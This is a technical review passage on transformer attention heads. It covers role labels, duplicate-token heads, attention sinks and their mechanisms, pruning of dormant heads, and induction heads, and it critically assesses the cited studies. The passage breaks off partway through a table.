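Many researchers describe each head as having one job. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists heads that attend to repeated tokens, heads that attend to the rarest words, and heads that spread their attention evenly over the options of a multiple-choice question. Such labels often come from tasks that researchers chose to bring out the behaviour.

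In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) gave models sequences of random tokens in which one token occurs twice. Xu measured how much attention each head gave, from the last token, to six kinds of target, including the previous token, the first token and the token after the earlier occurrence. Xu labelled a head by its strongest target if that target received at least 30 times the attention it would get from an even spread, which is about 12% of the head's attention in a 256-token sequence.

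Xu could therefore call a head a previous-token head while Oskin calls it diffuse, and both would be correct. Xu's label describes what the head does when a probe presents a particular pattern, while Oskin's census measures how the head divides its attention over a novel, where that pattern may be absent or compete with many others.

Xu reports that 17 to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work in models of 124 to 410 million parameters, and treats this fraction as roughly constant across sizes. This main count needs more caution because it covers only the heads whose output varies most with the input. These were the top 30 of 144 heads in two models and the top 80 of 384 in the third, so the result could not have exceeded 21% in any of them. In the larger models, at least 70% of all heads passed the threshold as first-token heads.

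The labels can be misleading. Mudarisov and colleagues call 6 to 17% of heads "Retrievers", but these heads mostly read from their own position. A head gets this name when the current token most often makes the largest contribution, measured as attention times value length. Lookup would be more likely among the heads they call "Reset", where neither the first token nor the current one most often makes the largest contribution. These make up 53% of the heads in Mistral-7B, although the label doesn't distinguish heads that find one relevant word from heads that average.

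There is also direct evidence that one head can do several jobs. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a second network to split the attention output of GPT-2 small, a decoder with 144 heads, into simpler features. They inspected the ten features most strongly tied to each head. All ten were closely related to one another in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads have at least two roles. This estimate relied on human judgement, so they also tested one head in layer 10 by ablating it. It mattered more than any other head in that layer both for copying digits from earlier in a text and for completing web addresses.

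*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) split attention layers into smaller learned units and found that about 25% of these units were spread over several heads. A lookup spread out this way would be hard to see in any single head's attention pattern.

### Heads that detect repeated words

Some heads match content but may have little to retrieve. *The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) compares them to Bloom filters, data structures that test whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter never misses an item that is in the set, but it sometimes wrongly reports that other items are in it.

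Balogh wrote 100 sentences in which a word such as "doctor" occurs twice, and matched each with one version that had no repeat and another that used a synonym. In GPT-2 small, three heads in the first two layers put 45 to 48% of their attention on the first occurrence of a repeated word. In the versions without a repeat, they put less than 1% on an earlier word. On 761 Wikipedia passages, the same heads' attention to a token's first occurrence was 23 to 54 times higher than to non-repeated positions.

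These heads tolerate inexact matches to different degrees. When Balogh replaced the repeated word with one whose embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.9 to it, the most precise head gave a false alarm 37% of the time and the least precise 85%. At a similarity of 0.5, the most precise head gave no false alarms. One would expect this from a dot product between queries and keys, since similar words get similar scores.

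The evidence that these heads work like Bloom filters is weaker than the evidence for matching. A Bloom filter gives more false alarms as it fills up, and only one of the three heads did so. Its false-alarm rate was 63% with five different words in the context and reached 100% with 50. Balogh's formula fits this curve almost perfectly, but it has two adjustable parameters and was fitted to only five data points, three of them at 100%. The other two heads stayed at or below 4% even with 180 words. A fourth candidate turned out to attend to any earlier text. Its false alarms seemed to rise as the context filled, but in that experiment the sequences also got longer as Balogh added words, and the rise vanished once Balogh fixed the length.

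Balogh suggests that what these heads return is secondary but didn't test this. The architecture supports the idea for the two heads in the first layer, whose values come directly from the embedding and position of the token they read. A later "doctor" already has the same embedding as an earlier one, so reading the earlier one can add little beyond the fact that the word occurred before, and where.

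The three heads are also among the four strongest duplicate-token heads, a type that other researchers had already identified in GPT-2 small. They also do more than detect repeats. When Balogh replaced the output of each of the original four candidates with its average, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 9.3% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13.0% on sentences without one.

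### Whether roles recur across training runs

If a head's role depended on the model's random initialization, findings about individual heads would apply only to one trained copy of the model. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 small model designs repeatedly, with 50 runs for each of the smaller ones and five for each version of GPT-2 small. For every head in one run, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. They measured similarity as the cosine between the two heads' attention matrices, averaged over 100 prompts.

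In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of heads across runs fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers of deeper models tended to be the least stable, and longer prompts lowered similarity. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps weights from growing too large, made heads more alike across runs with almost no change in performance. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, so different sets of heads may produce similar representations.

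These scores probably overstate how similar the heads' functions are. Suppose two heads each put 80% of their attention on the first token and the other 20% on different words. The cosine between their weights is 0.94, even though their attention overlaps only on the first token.

Xu's results suggest that some roles recur across trained models, but in different layers or heads. Three models of different sizes each had one head that attended to the previous token far more selectively than the rest, but it was in layer 6 of one model, layer 3 of another and layer 5 of the third. Xu also trained a small model six times on children's stories that sometimes included a code word and a later question whose answer was that word. The model learned to answer in all six runs, but the heads that Xu's method picked out differed between runs. In one run, the method picked out four heads in the first layer.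 Zeroing them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while zeroing four others in that layer had no effect.

In another run, the method picked four heads in the last two layers, and zeroing them cut accuracy from 53% to 27%. Zeroing the same four first-layer positions as in the other run cut accuracy to 25%, which Xu takes as a sign that the two runs share part of their mechanism. But heads within a layer are interchangeable at the start of training, so there is no reason to expect the same positions to learn the same function in both runs. Xu's random control for this run removed heads only from the last two layers, so the drop may only mean that this run depends on its first layer in general.

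## Why heads put attention on a token that matches nothing

In Oskin's census of Mistral-7B, sinks took 60% of all attention. The usual explanation is that softmax weights have to add up to one at every token, even when a head has nothing to find. For example, when a head that links objects to their verbs processes a comma, no key may stand out, and the head would then add an average of all the values to the residual stream. Unlike a database, the head can't return an empty result, but it can come close if some token has a key that always scores high and a value close to zero.

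Xiao and colleagues named the attention sink in 2023, while looking for an efficient way to process very long texts. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026), Xiao's group kept only the most recent tokens' keys and values in memory. Perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude as soon as the first few tokens dropped out, and keeping four of those tokens brought it back down. The four tokens carry almost no meaning, so the model must have used them for something else.

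### The sink as a threshold

Suppose a head attends over 100 ordinary keys that all score 0 and a sink that scores 8 and has a value of zero. Since e^8 is about 2,981, the sink takes 2,981/3,081 of the weight, or 97%, and the head returns 3% of the ordinary keys' average value. If one ordinary key now scores 12, it takes 98% of the weight, since e^12 is about 162,755, and the sink's share falls to 2%.

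| Score of the best ordinary key | Its weight | The sink's weight | Its weight if there were no sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 97% | 1% |
| 6 | 12% | 86% | 80% |
| 8 | 49% | 49% | 97% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 98% | 2% | 99.9% |

The sink makes little difference to a strong match but suppresses a weak one. A key that scores 6 would dominate the output without the sink, but with it the key gets an eighth of the weight.

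Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, give the general formula. Let s be the sink's score, and let L be the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. If the sink's value is zero, the head returns what it would have returned without the sink, multiplied by

σ(L − s), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When one key stands out, L is close to that key's score, so the head's output drops to half when that score is about equal to the sink's. The sink changes only the size of the head's output, because the other tokens keep the same weights relative to one another.

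Without the sink, the head in the example would return the whole average instead of 3% of it, or about 31 times as much. The same change in many heads at once could explain the jump in perplexity that Xiao and colleagues saw.

Like any other key, the sink gets less of the weight as the text gets longer. With 2,981 other keys that all score 0, it gets only half of the weight even though none of them match, and with 100,000 it gets 3%. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured sinks by the percentage of heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. This percentage tended to fall as the input got longer.

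### How a trained model builds a sink

Gu and colleagues found that the first token in Llama-3-8B scored high because its key pointed in nearly the same direction as most queries, even though the key was much shorter than average. Its value vector was also much shorter than average, as the threshold account requires.

The unusual direction comes from a few very large numbers in the residual stream. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found entries up to 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama-2-7B, they occurred in only two of the vector's dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their size hardly depended on the input.

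Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how Llama and Qwen models turn these numbers into a sink. Because of the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. This pushes its vector towards a direction that one or two early feed-forward layers amplify enormously. More than 98% of the words in each model's vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first, but rarely elsewhere. The residual stream then carries the large entries through the middle layers, until a late layer cancels them by adding similar numbers with the opposite sign.

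Before each attention layer, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard length. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, two equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1. Rescaling turns the two large entries into about 45 and the others into about 0.05. Almost everything that distinguished one word from another disappears, so the key matrix receives nearly the same input whatever the first word was. The resulting keys vary in only one or two dimensions. In a head with a sink, most queries lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of ordinary tokens.

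Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested which of these steps are necessary for a sink by training 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each and changing one design choice at a time. In the standard model, 46.0% of heads had a sink by Gu and colleagues' measure, and the largest activation was 3,818. One change to the rescaling step cut the largest activation to 92 but left sinks in 42.0% of heads. Another cut it to 153, and the share of heads with sinks rose to 61.0%. Models commonly form sinks through massive activations, but these results show that sinks can form without them.

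The size of the heads mattered much more. With 8 dimensions per head, 4.1% of heads had a sink, compared with 46.0% at 128 dimensions. Larger heads also give a model more capacity, so Sun, Canziani and colleagues repeated the test with the total number of dimensions across heads held fixed. Sinks appeared in 11.0% of heads in a model with 512 heads of 8 dimensions, and in 52.1% in a model with 16 heads of 256 dimensions. They attribute this to the room a head needs to keep the sink's key separate from the other keys. If a sink occupies one or two dimensions, it takes a large part of an 8-dimensional head but very little of a 128-dimensional one.

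### The circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2's attention sink forms differently. The model adds a learned vector to each token's embedding to mark the token's position, and each head adds another learned vector, the query bias, to every query. The score therefore contains a term that depends on the key and the query bias but not on the current token. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* that this term is far larger for the first position than for any other. The first feed-forward layer gives the first position's vector massive activations, which the key matrices turn into a key that aligns with the query bias.

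A test of this account used 300 inputs of ordinary language, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. It measured how much attention the tokens in the second half of each input gave to the first token in layers 4 to 11.

| Change to the model | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 1.7% |
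| Swap the two positions' signals after the first feed-forward layer | 3.5% |
| Make the same swap using the unprocessed position vectors | 55.7% |
| Erase the first token's word embedding | 56.1% |
| Skip all feed-forward layers | 28.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 9.9% |
| Cut the key matrices' access to the three largest activations | 36.7% |
| Cut their access to three random entries | 56.3% |

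Changing the first token's position nearly removed the sink, while erasing the word itself made almost no difference. Queries in GPT-2 therefore match the first token by its position, regardless of what the current token means. This explanation is incomplete because almost half of the sink remained without query biases.

It also doesn't apply to every transformer. Many models without query biases still have sinks, and Gu and colleagues found sinks in a model with no position signals. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce the same behaviour through different circuits.

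Gu and colleagues' experiments support the idea that a sink needs a key unlike the others. With random words as input, 75% of the heads in Mistral-7B still had a sink on the first token, but none did when the input was a single repeated word. Every token in the repeated input has the same hidden state and the same massive activations, so no key has an advantage.

### Moving a sink by editing keys

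*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* tests the key's role more directly. A vision-language model converts an image into tokens and processes them together with text. All the models studied have a sink in the text, and in some, a few image tokens also act as sinks. In models whose layers can all attend to the whole prompt, the keys of these image tokens point in almost exactly the same direction as the text sink's key.

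The researchers edited keys in one layer of each of four such models, using 20 images. When they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens' share of the attention within the image rose from almost nothing to between 91% and 97%. With random keys of the same length, the share was at most 9%.

That maximum depends on a correction for one model, Pixtral, where random keys at first drew 64%. Pixtral's ordinary image keys point away from the sink direction, so even a key with no component along that direction outscored them. The share dropped to 1% once the researchers set the random keys' component along the sink direction to the median for the image. A key becomes a sink by scoring higher than its competitors, so their directions matter as well as its own.

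Removing the sink direction from a key is a more informative test than copying a sink's key, because copying a key that already gets most of the attention was bound to work to some extent. In three models, removing the sink direction from the keys of existing image sinks cut their share of the attention within the image to zero, from between 36% and 75%. Removing a random direction changed it by two percentage points at most. In Pixtral, the sink's share at first only halved, from 49% to 25%. It fell to zero when the researchers used the median there too.

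Removing image sinks throughout the network mostly sent the attention back to the text sink and changed accuracy by at most three points. The threshold formula would lead us to expect this. Two sinks that both score 8 against 100 keys scoring 0 get 49% of the attention each. If one is removed, the other gets 97%, so the head returns about 3% of the average value instead of 2%.

Gemma-4 models are an exception. Most of their layers attend only to nearby tokens, so they can't reach the text sink. Image tokens act as sinks in those layers, but their values are of ordinary size and supply most of the attention output, so attending to them doesn't let a head return nothing.

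### Other ways to return nothing

If heads use sinks because their weights must add up to one, sinks should disappear when that constraint is removed. Gu and colleagues tested this with 60-million-parameter models. They replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight separately, and the share of heads with a sink fell from 18.2% to 0.4%. When they rescaled the sigmoid's weights to add up to one, the share was 30.2%. Both versions used the same sigmoid, so the difference is good evidence that the constraint causes sinks. In models with 1 billion parameters, the unscaled sigmoid cut the share from 45.1% to 2.5%, with slightly worse predictions.

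But the constraint alone doesn't produce sinks. Rizwan and colleagues removed almost all the sink from a very small model by changing only its training objective. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model only on predictions at least 1,024 tokens into a text, 13.0% of its heads had sinks instead of 46.0%. They suggest sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

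A less drastic change keeps the softmax and adds 1 to its denominator, as Miller proposed in 2023. This is equivalent to adding a sink with a score of 0 and a value of zero. With 100 ordinary keys that score 0, the extra term gets only 1% of the weight. To raise that to 97%, the model would have to learn to give those keys scores of about −8.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models replace the 1 with e^b, where b is a number learned for each head. Fu and colleagues found no first-token sink in the 20-billion-parameter version, but they also point out that the first token still gets substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has a parameter similar to b. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a learned sink absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. The final MiniMax design leaves the parameter out.

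One possible reason is that b is the same for every query. The first token's score depends on the query, so a head can use it to set a high threshold for one word and a low one for another. This explanation fits the results of Gu and colleagues, who gave each head a learned key with a value of zero. That key's score also depends on the query. In the resulting model, 73.3% of heads used the key as a sink, and none used the first token. But their models were much smaller, and a fair test would compare a learned number with a learned key in the same large model.

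The same experiment showed that the sink's value matters. When Gu and colleagues fixed the value at a vector of length 20 instead of zero, only 1.5% of heads used the learned key as a sink, while 25.9% used the first token.

Gating changes a head's output instead of its attention weights. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's hidden state. A head can then attend to any token and still add almost nothing to the residual stream. They trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model with different gates and measured the average attention on the first token.

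| Gate | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| One number for each entry of each head's output | 4.8% |
| One number for each head | 7.3% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| Applied to the values before mixing | 29.7% |
| The same for every input | 36.4% |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% |

To replace a sink, a gate apparently has to shut off a particular head for a particular query token. The gates that failed couldn't do this. A gate that can't go below one half can't silence a head, and it left the sink almost intact. A gate on the values can weaken a token, but only for all later queries at once. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same pattern in their models. Gates for each head that depended on the hidden state reduced the share of heads with sinks from 46.0% to between 4.5% and 6.4%, while fixed gates left it above 41%. Rizwan and colleagues couldn't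 reproduce the effect in models of about one million parameters, which may be too small to show it.

Fu and colleagues argue that sinks also make matching less precise, because queries have to stay close to the sink's key and ordinary keys have to stay away from it. Their evidence is plots of queries and keys, and small gains in benchmark scores for models without first-token sinks. Qiu and colleagues' results only partly support this argument. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, their gated model scored 79.8 and the ordinary one 79.5 at 32,000 tokens, a length both had trained on. After Qiu and colleagues extended both models' context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Sinks thus did little harm at the length used in training, and the larger gap at 128,000 tokens may have come from how well each model adapted to the extension.

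### Bias, threshold or empty pattern

Some researchers describe a sink as a bias, meaning a constant vector that the head adds for every token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) cites strong evidence for this: the sinks' contribution to a head's output has a very similar direction across tokens. But a threshold would also produce this result. If a head has one sink, the sink's contribution is always the same value vector multiplied by a positive weight, so its direction is the same whether the weight is 97% or 2%. Distinguishing a bias from a threshold requires measuring how much the size of the contribution varies.

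A Hopfield network can have a sink too, in the form of an empty pattern. The simplest way is to store the zero vector. Its dot product with any state is 0, so it adds 1 to the softmax denominator and nothing to the output, which gives Miller's formula. For a higher threshold, one can add a constant b to the energy:

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log(exp(βb) + Σᵢ exp(β xᵢᵀξ)) + ½ ξᵀξ + constant

A downhill step of size one then leads to

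ξ_new = σ(L − βb) X softmax(β Xᵀξ), with L = log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢᵀξ)

This is the ordinary Hopfield update multiplied by Fu and colleagues' threshold factor. When the update is repeated, the state shrinks to a point near zero and stays there if the threshold is high enough and no pattern matches well. The network can recall a pattern only if the pattern's dot product with itself is well above b.

The Hopfield account describes a learned sink parameter well, but a first-token sink less well. The first token has a real key, and a Hopfield network outputs the matched pattern itself, so a query that matched the first token would settle at that token's key, not near zero. In a transformer, the output is close to zero because of the value matrix, which the Hopfield update lacks.

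For the single step a head takes, the empty pattern also implies nothing beyond what follows from the softmax. It doesn't explain why the first token becomes the sink, why small heads seldom have one, or why a gate removes it, so it redescribes sinks more than it explains them. It does show that heavy attention to a sink is compatible with associative memory, since a memory needs some way to reject a poor match. This applies only to heads whose attention leaves the sink when a good match appears, and the energy function doesn't identify those heads.

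## Whether dormant heads are idle or doing something else

If a head attends to a sink because it has found no match, removing the head while it is on the sink should hardly change the model's output, and its attention should leave the sink when a matching key appears. Removing a head that stayed on the sink for every input could also have little effect, but that would not be evidence of lookup.

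### Heads that leave the sink

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found a head in the middle of Llama-2-7B that switches between active and dormant states. On Wikipedia articles it attended mostly to the first token, and on computer code from GitHub it attended to many different tokens. Setting its output to zero clearly raised the model's loss on code but barely affected it on the articles. Code and prose differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't identify what makes the head active.

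Guo and colleagues studied the switch by training a one-layer model with a single head on artificial text. Most characters followed the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare. But after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character repeated the one before the trigger, so "h" followed "ht". The trained head attended to the start token at ordinary characters and to the preceding character at triggers. Without the head, the model copied worse than chance but predicted ordinary characters as well as before.

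*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer model needs a sink to solve a task of this kind. To bring its error close to zero, the model must put nearly all its attention on the start token wherever there is no trigger. If the attention weights don't have to add up to one, the model can solve the same task without a sink.

In this small model, the current character alone determines whether the head becomes active, and the active head attends to a fixed position, so the switch isn't associative retrieval. A first-layer head in Gemma 7B is slightly closer to it. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that this head attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. The content of the key matters for this head, but only at one position.

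Li (2026) ran a better test in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, using induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. On ordinary passages of 128 tokens, these heads mostly attended to the first token. Three of them in GPT-2 small gave it 79 to 97% of their attention. Li then fed the models the same string of random tokens twice in a row. During the first copy, when there was nothing to find, the induction heads still attended to the first token. During the second, 84 to 93% of their attention went to the matching places in the first copy. Both copies contain the same tokens, so the identity of the current token can't explain the change.

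Li also measured how well each head's attention pattern, applied repeatedly, preserves differences between tokens. A head that reads only the first token gives every position the same content and scores 1. The induction heads in GPT-2 scored 1.0 to 1.6 on ordinary text and 2.0 to 2.8 on the repeated strings. Because a change in how concentrated the attention is could explain part of this rise, Li compared each pattern with a version that shuffled every token's weights among the positions it could see. Relative to this baseline, the scores still rose by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.3.

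The rise was larger in heads that behaved more like induction heads, with correlations of 0.43 in GPT-2, 0.44 in Pythia-410m and 0.18 in Llama-3-8B. The Llama correlation is weak, so most of the variation among its heads has some other cause. The experiment used exact copies of long random strings, which are much stronger matches than those usually found in ordinary text. It shows that induction heads can shift attention from the sink to a match, but not how good the match has to be.

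### Empty sinks and broadcasting sinks

Many tokens could also attend to a sink because it holds something they all need. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, call this broadcasting and contrast it with a null sink, which lets a head add almost nothing. They examined the sink's value vector to distinguish the two, because the attention patterns can look identical.

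Suppose a sink gets at least 1 − ε of a head's attention and the head's output has length at most δ. If V is the length of the longest value vector, the length of the sink's own value is at most

(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If a head puts 95% of its attention on the sink and its output is no longer than a tenth of V, the sink's value vector can be at most about 0.16V long. A strong null sink must have a short value vector because the other tokens have too little weight to cancel a long one. A broadcasting sink has a value vector of ordinary length, and the head adds multiples of that vector to every token.

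Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, a transformer that processes images. Sinks in the early and middle layers had values less than a fifth of the usual length. A second group, in deeper layers, had ordinary values and added nearly the same vector everywhere. The researchers also edited sinks in pretrained vision models and measured how much the final image representation changed.

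| Change | Null sink | Broadcasting sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | little effect | large effect |
| Use a sink's value from another image | little effect | much less than with an ordinary value |
| Use an ordinary token's value | large effect | large effect |
| Remove attention to the sink | large effect | large effect |

The second row makes it less likely that broadcasting sinks pass on information about the image. If another image's sink value works almost as well, the head is mostly adding a constant. In these tests, neither kind of sink seems to return content that the head has looked up.

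The results don't transfer directly to language models, because tokens in a vision transformer can attend in both directions. In a decoder, a fixed start token has the same value in every text, so it can broadcast only a constant, but a sink later in the text, such as a full stop, can hold information about the words before it.

Evidence from language models suggests that heads attending mostly to the first token are idle. Fu and colleagues set the first token's value to zero in every head that gave it more than 75% of its attention, and benchmark scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. But a large share of attention on a sink token doesn't guarantee that a head can be removed without harm. In models that handle other media as well as text, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that removing heads with similar sink scores could help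 or hurt performance.

Null and broadcasting sinks also respond differently to gates. When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision model with gates, null sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. A gate replaces a null sink because both let a head return nothing, but it can't supply a shared vector as a broadcasting sink does.

### Marking tokens and limiting mixing

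Sinks that appear later in a text might label groups of tokens. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose a mechanism called "catch, tag, release". A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, the head adds the same vector to each of them as a tag, and later layers use the tag to distinguish the group from other tokens.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a model that must average the numbers after a separator. Given 4, 9, separator, 2, 6, the answer is 4. In the first layer, the 2 and the 6 attend to the separator, which adds a very large number to a spare coordinate of their vectors. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to all the tokens marked this way and to no others, so it returns the average of 2 and 6. They prove that suitable weights solve the task this way for any sequence. This shows that the mechanism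 works, but it doesn't show that trained language models use it.

Their evidence from a trained model comes from Phi-3 Medium, where one early head had two sinks and its outputs formed two clusters according to which sink each token had attended to. A similar grouping appeared in layer 17. But tokens that attend to different sinks also tend to come from different parts of the text, which could keep them apart without any tag. A more direct test would be to give one group the other sink's value and check whether later heads confuse the two groups.

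Zhang and colleagues also compressed the model by 50% with three methods, one of which preserved sinks that the other two lost. All three versions scored about equally on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, when the prompt contained no worked examples. As the number of examples grew, the version with its sinks intact began to outscore the other two. This fits the idea that tags help to separate the examples, but the compression methods also changed much else in the model.

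If the account is right, a head that seems idle could be setting up a later lookup, because the tag it writes becomes part of the keys that later heads match. Zhang and colleagues apply this account only to later sinks, and they accept that the first-token sink may simply switch heads off.

Barbero and colleagues explain sinks by their effect on the whole network. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. A sink slows this mixing by taking attention that would otherwise go to ordinary tokens. They derive a bound on how much a change in one token can affect another after L layers. The bound sums the products of the attention weights along every route between the two tokens, so small weights on ordinary tokens keep it low.

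They tested this in Gemma 7B by changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best". Without the start token, the change spread much more strongly to other tokens' vectors. They also expected larger models to have more sinks, since more layers mean more mixing. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token over 80% of their attention was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. In small models trained on equal amounts of text, sinks were almost absent with a context of 128 tokens and became common with longer contexts.

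These trends don't favour limited mixing over the no-match account, because a longer text also gives a head more irrelevant keys to ignore. The two accounts are compatible, since the no-match account describes what a head does when it finds no match, and limited mixing explains why that helps the whole network.

Barbero and colleagues also showed that a model can depend on a sink even if the heads using it return almost nothing. They trained a small model on texts that all began with the same start token. Leaving that token out at test time cut the share of heads with a sink from 91% to almost zero and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Deleting a dormant head, by contrast, removes only a small output.

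Li's experiments give reason for some caution about such losses. Holding three of the residual stream's massive activations fixed in Llama-3-8B cut attention on the first token from 68% to 5% and raised the loss from 3.2 to 14.1. The same intervention left the sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia intact, but their losses also more than doubled. Much of the increase in Llama's loss may therefore have nothing to do with the sink.

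### Removing dormant heads

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) argue that heads with strong sinks are largely redundant. They ranked heads by average attention to the start token and removed them by zeroing their part of the output matrix. In Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, removing any one of the highest-ranked heads left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged. Removing lower-ranked heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy.

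Removing many heads at once gave a less reassuring result. These are the scores for Qwen3-4B before and after pruning at a ratio of 12.5%.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.701 | 0.690 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 0.442 | 0.376 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.750 | 0.543 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.861 | 0.317 |

Sok and colleagues used MMLU questions both to rank the heads and to evaluate them, so they selected heads that were dormant on that benchmark. These heads would seem almost useless if judged by MMLU alone, but some may become active during arithmetic, as Guo and colleagues' head does on code.

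Another possibility is that small errors accumulate. An MMLU answer is a single choice, but a GSM8K solution can run to a hundred tokens or more. An extra 1% risk of a fatal error at each of 100 tokens would leave 37% of the previously correct solutions intact, which is about the drop in the table. Measuring the removed heads' attention on GSM8K would help distinguish these explanations. The loss also varied between models, and Gemma-3-12B kept 93% of its GSM8K score at the same pruning ratio.

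Ranking heads by sink attention can be badly misleading. On ordinary text, three induction heads in GPT-2 place at least 79% of their attention on the first token, so they could be among the first removed under such a ranking. Li also tested whether summaries of attention patterns, including the share on the first token, could predict which heads matter most when ablated. None of the summaries predicted this in any of the three models.

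The size of a head's output is a better guide to whether it is inactive than its attention to the first token. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of spotting inactive heads in 14 models. They chose which heads to zero separately for each input instead of removing heads permanently. They could zero 4.6% of heads on average while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original when they selected heads by attention to the first token, and 12.2% when they used the best of the other measures for each model. The most reliable measure was the average length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer.

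Attention to the first token was an especially poor criterion for selecting heads in the OLMo-2 models. To select 15% of the heads in one of them on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to include heads with as little as 8% of their attention on the first token, so many of the selected heads may not have been attending to a sink. The selection also depended on the benchmark. The selected heads were mainly in late layers for MMLU, but many were in early layers for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

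Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, tried to restore such heads. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, 242 of 384 heads counted as healthy, which mainly meant giving the first token no more than half of their attention. Schallon replaced the query, key and value weights of the others with random numbers, set their output weights to zero and trained only those heads. After two rounds, 379 heads were healthy. Further training without the reset had restored none.

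A head can have a healthy attention pattern without doing useful work, and the evidence that the revived heads are useful is mixed. Perplexity on the training text fell from 16.99 to 15.10, but on 12 unrelated prompts it rose from 21.45 to 28.76. A version trained on general web text improved on new web text, from 32.42 to 29.30, but also got worse on the prompts. Both versions may simply have adapted to their training text. Resetting 14 healthy heads along with the dormant ones lowered perplexity on the training text further, so the gain isn't specific to dormant heads. Ablating the revived heads would show whether the model had come to depend on them.

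BLOOM represents position with ALiBi, which lowers a key's score in proportion to its distance from the query, at a different rate in each head. Schallon attributes the sinks to the steepest rates, but the paper's figures show the reverse. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty is 70.71 in the first head of each layer, where sinks are less common, and 0.39 in the last, where they are frequent. More likely, a head with a steep penalty can't use the first token as a sink because the token's score drops too low within a few dozen words.

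## Induction heads as lookup in the context

Researchers can explain the lookup done by induction heads in more detail than that of any other heads. If "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a text, for example, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after a later "Mrs". The head also shifts its attention away from the sink when a match appears. Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in two-layer models without feed-forward layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then searched for them in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, and reported the results in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

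### The circuit step by step

Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A and has to predict the next one. Two heads in different layers work together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current token's residual stream. The vector at B then holds two pieces of information: this token is B, and the token before it was A.
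2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from the information about the preceding token. Its query at the last position encodes A, so it matches the key at B.
3. The induction head's value at B encodes B itself. The head adds this value to the residual stream at the last position, which makes B the likely next token.

| Position | Token | Key encodes | Matches the query A? | Value encodes |
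|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | no preceding token | no | A |
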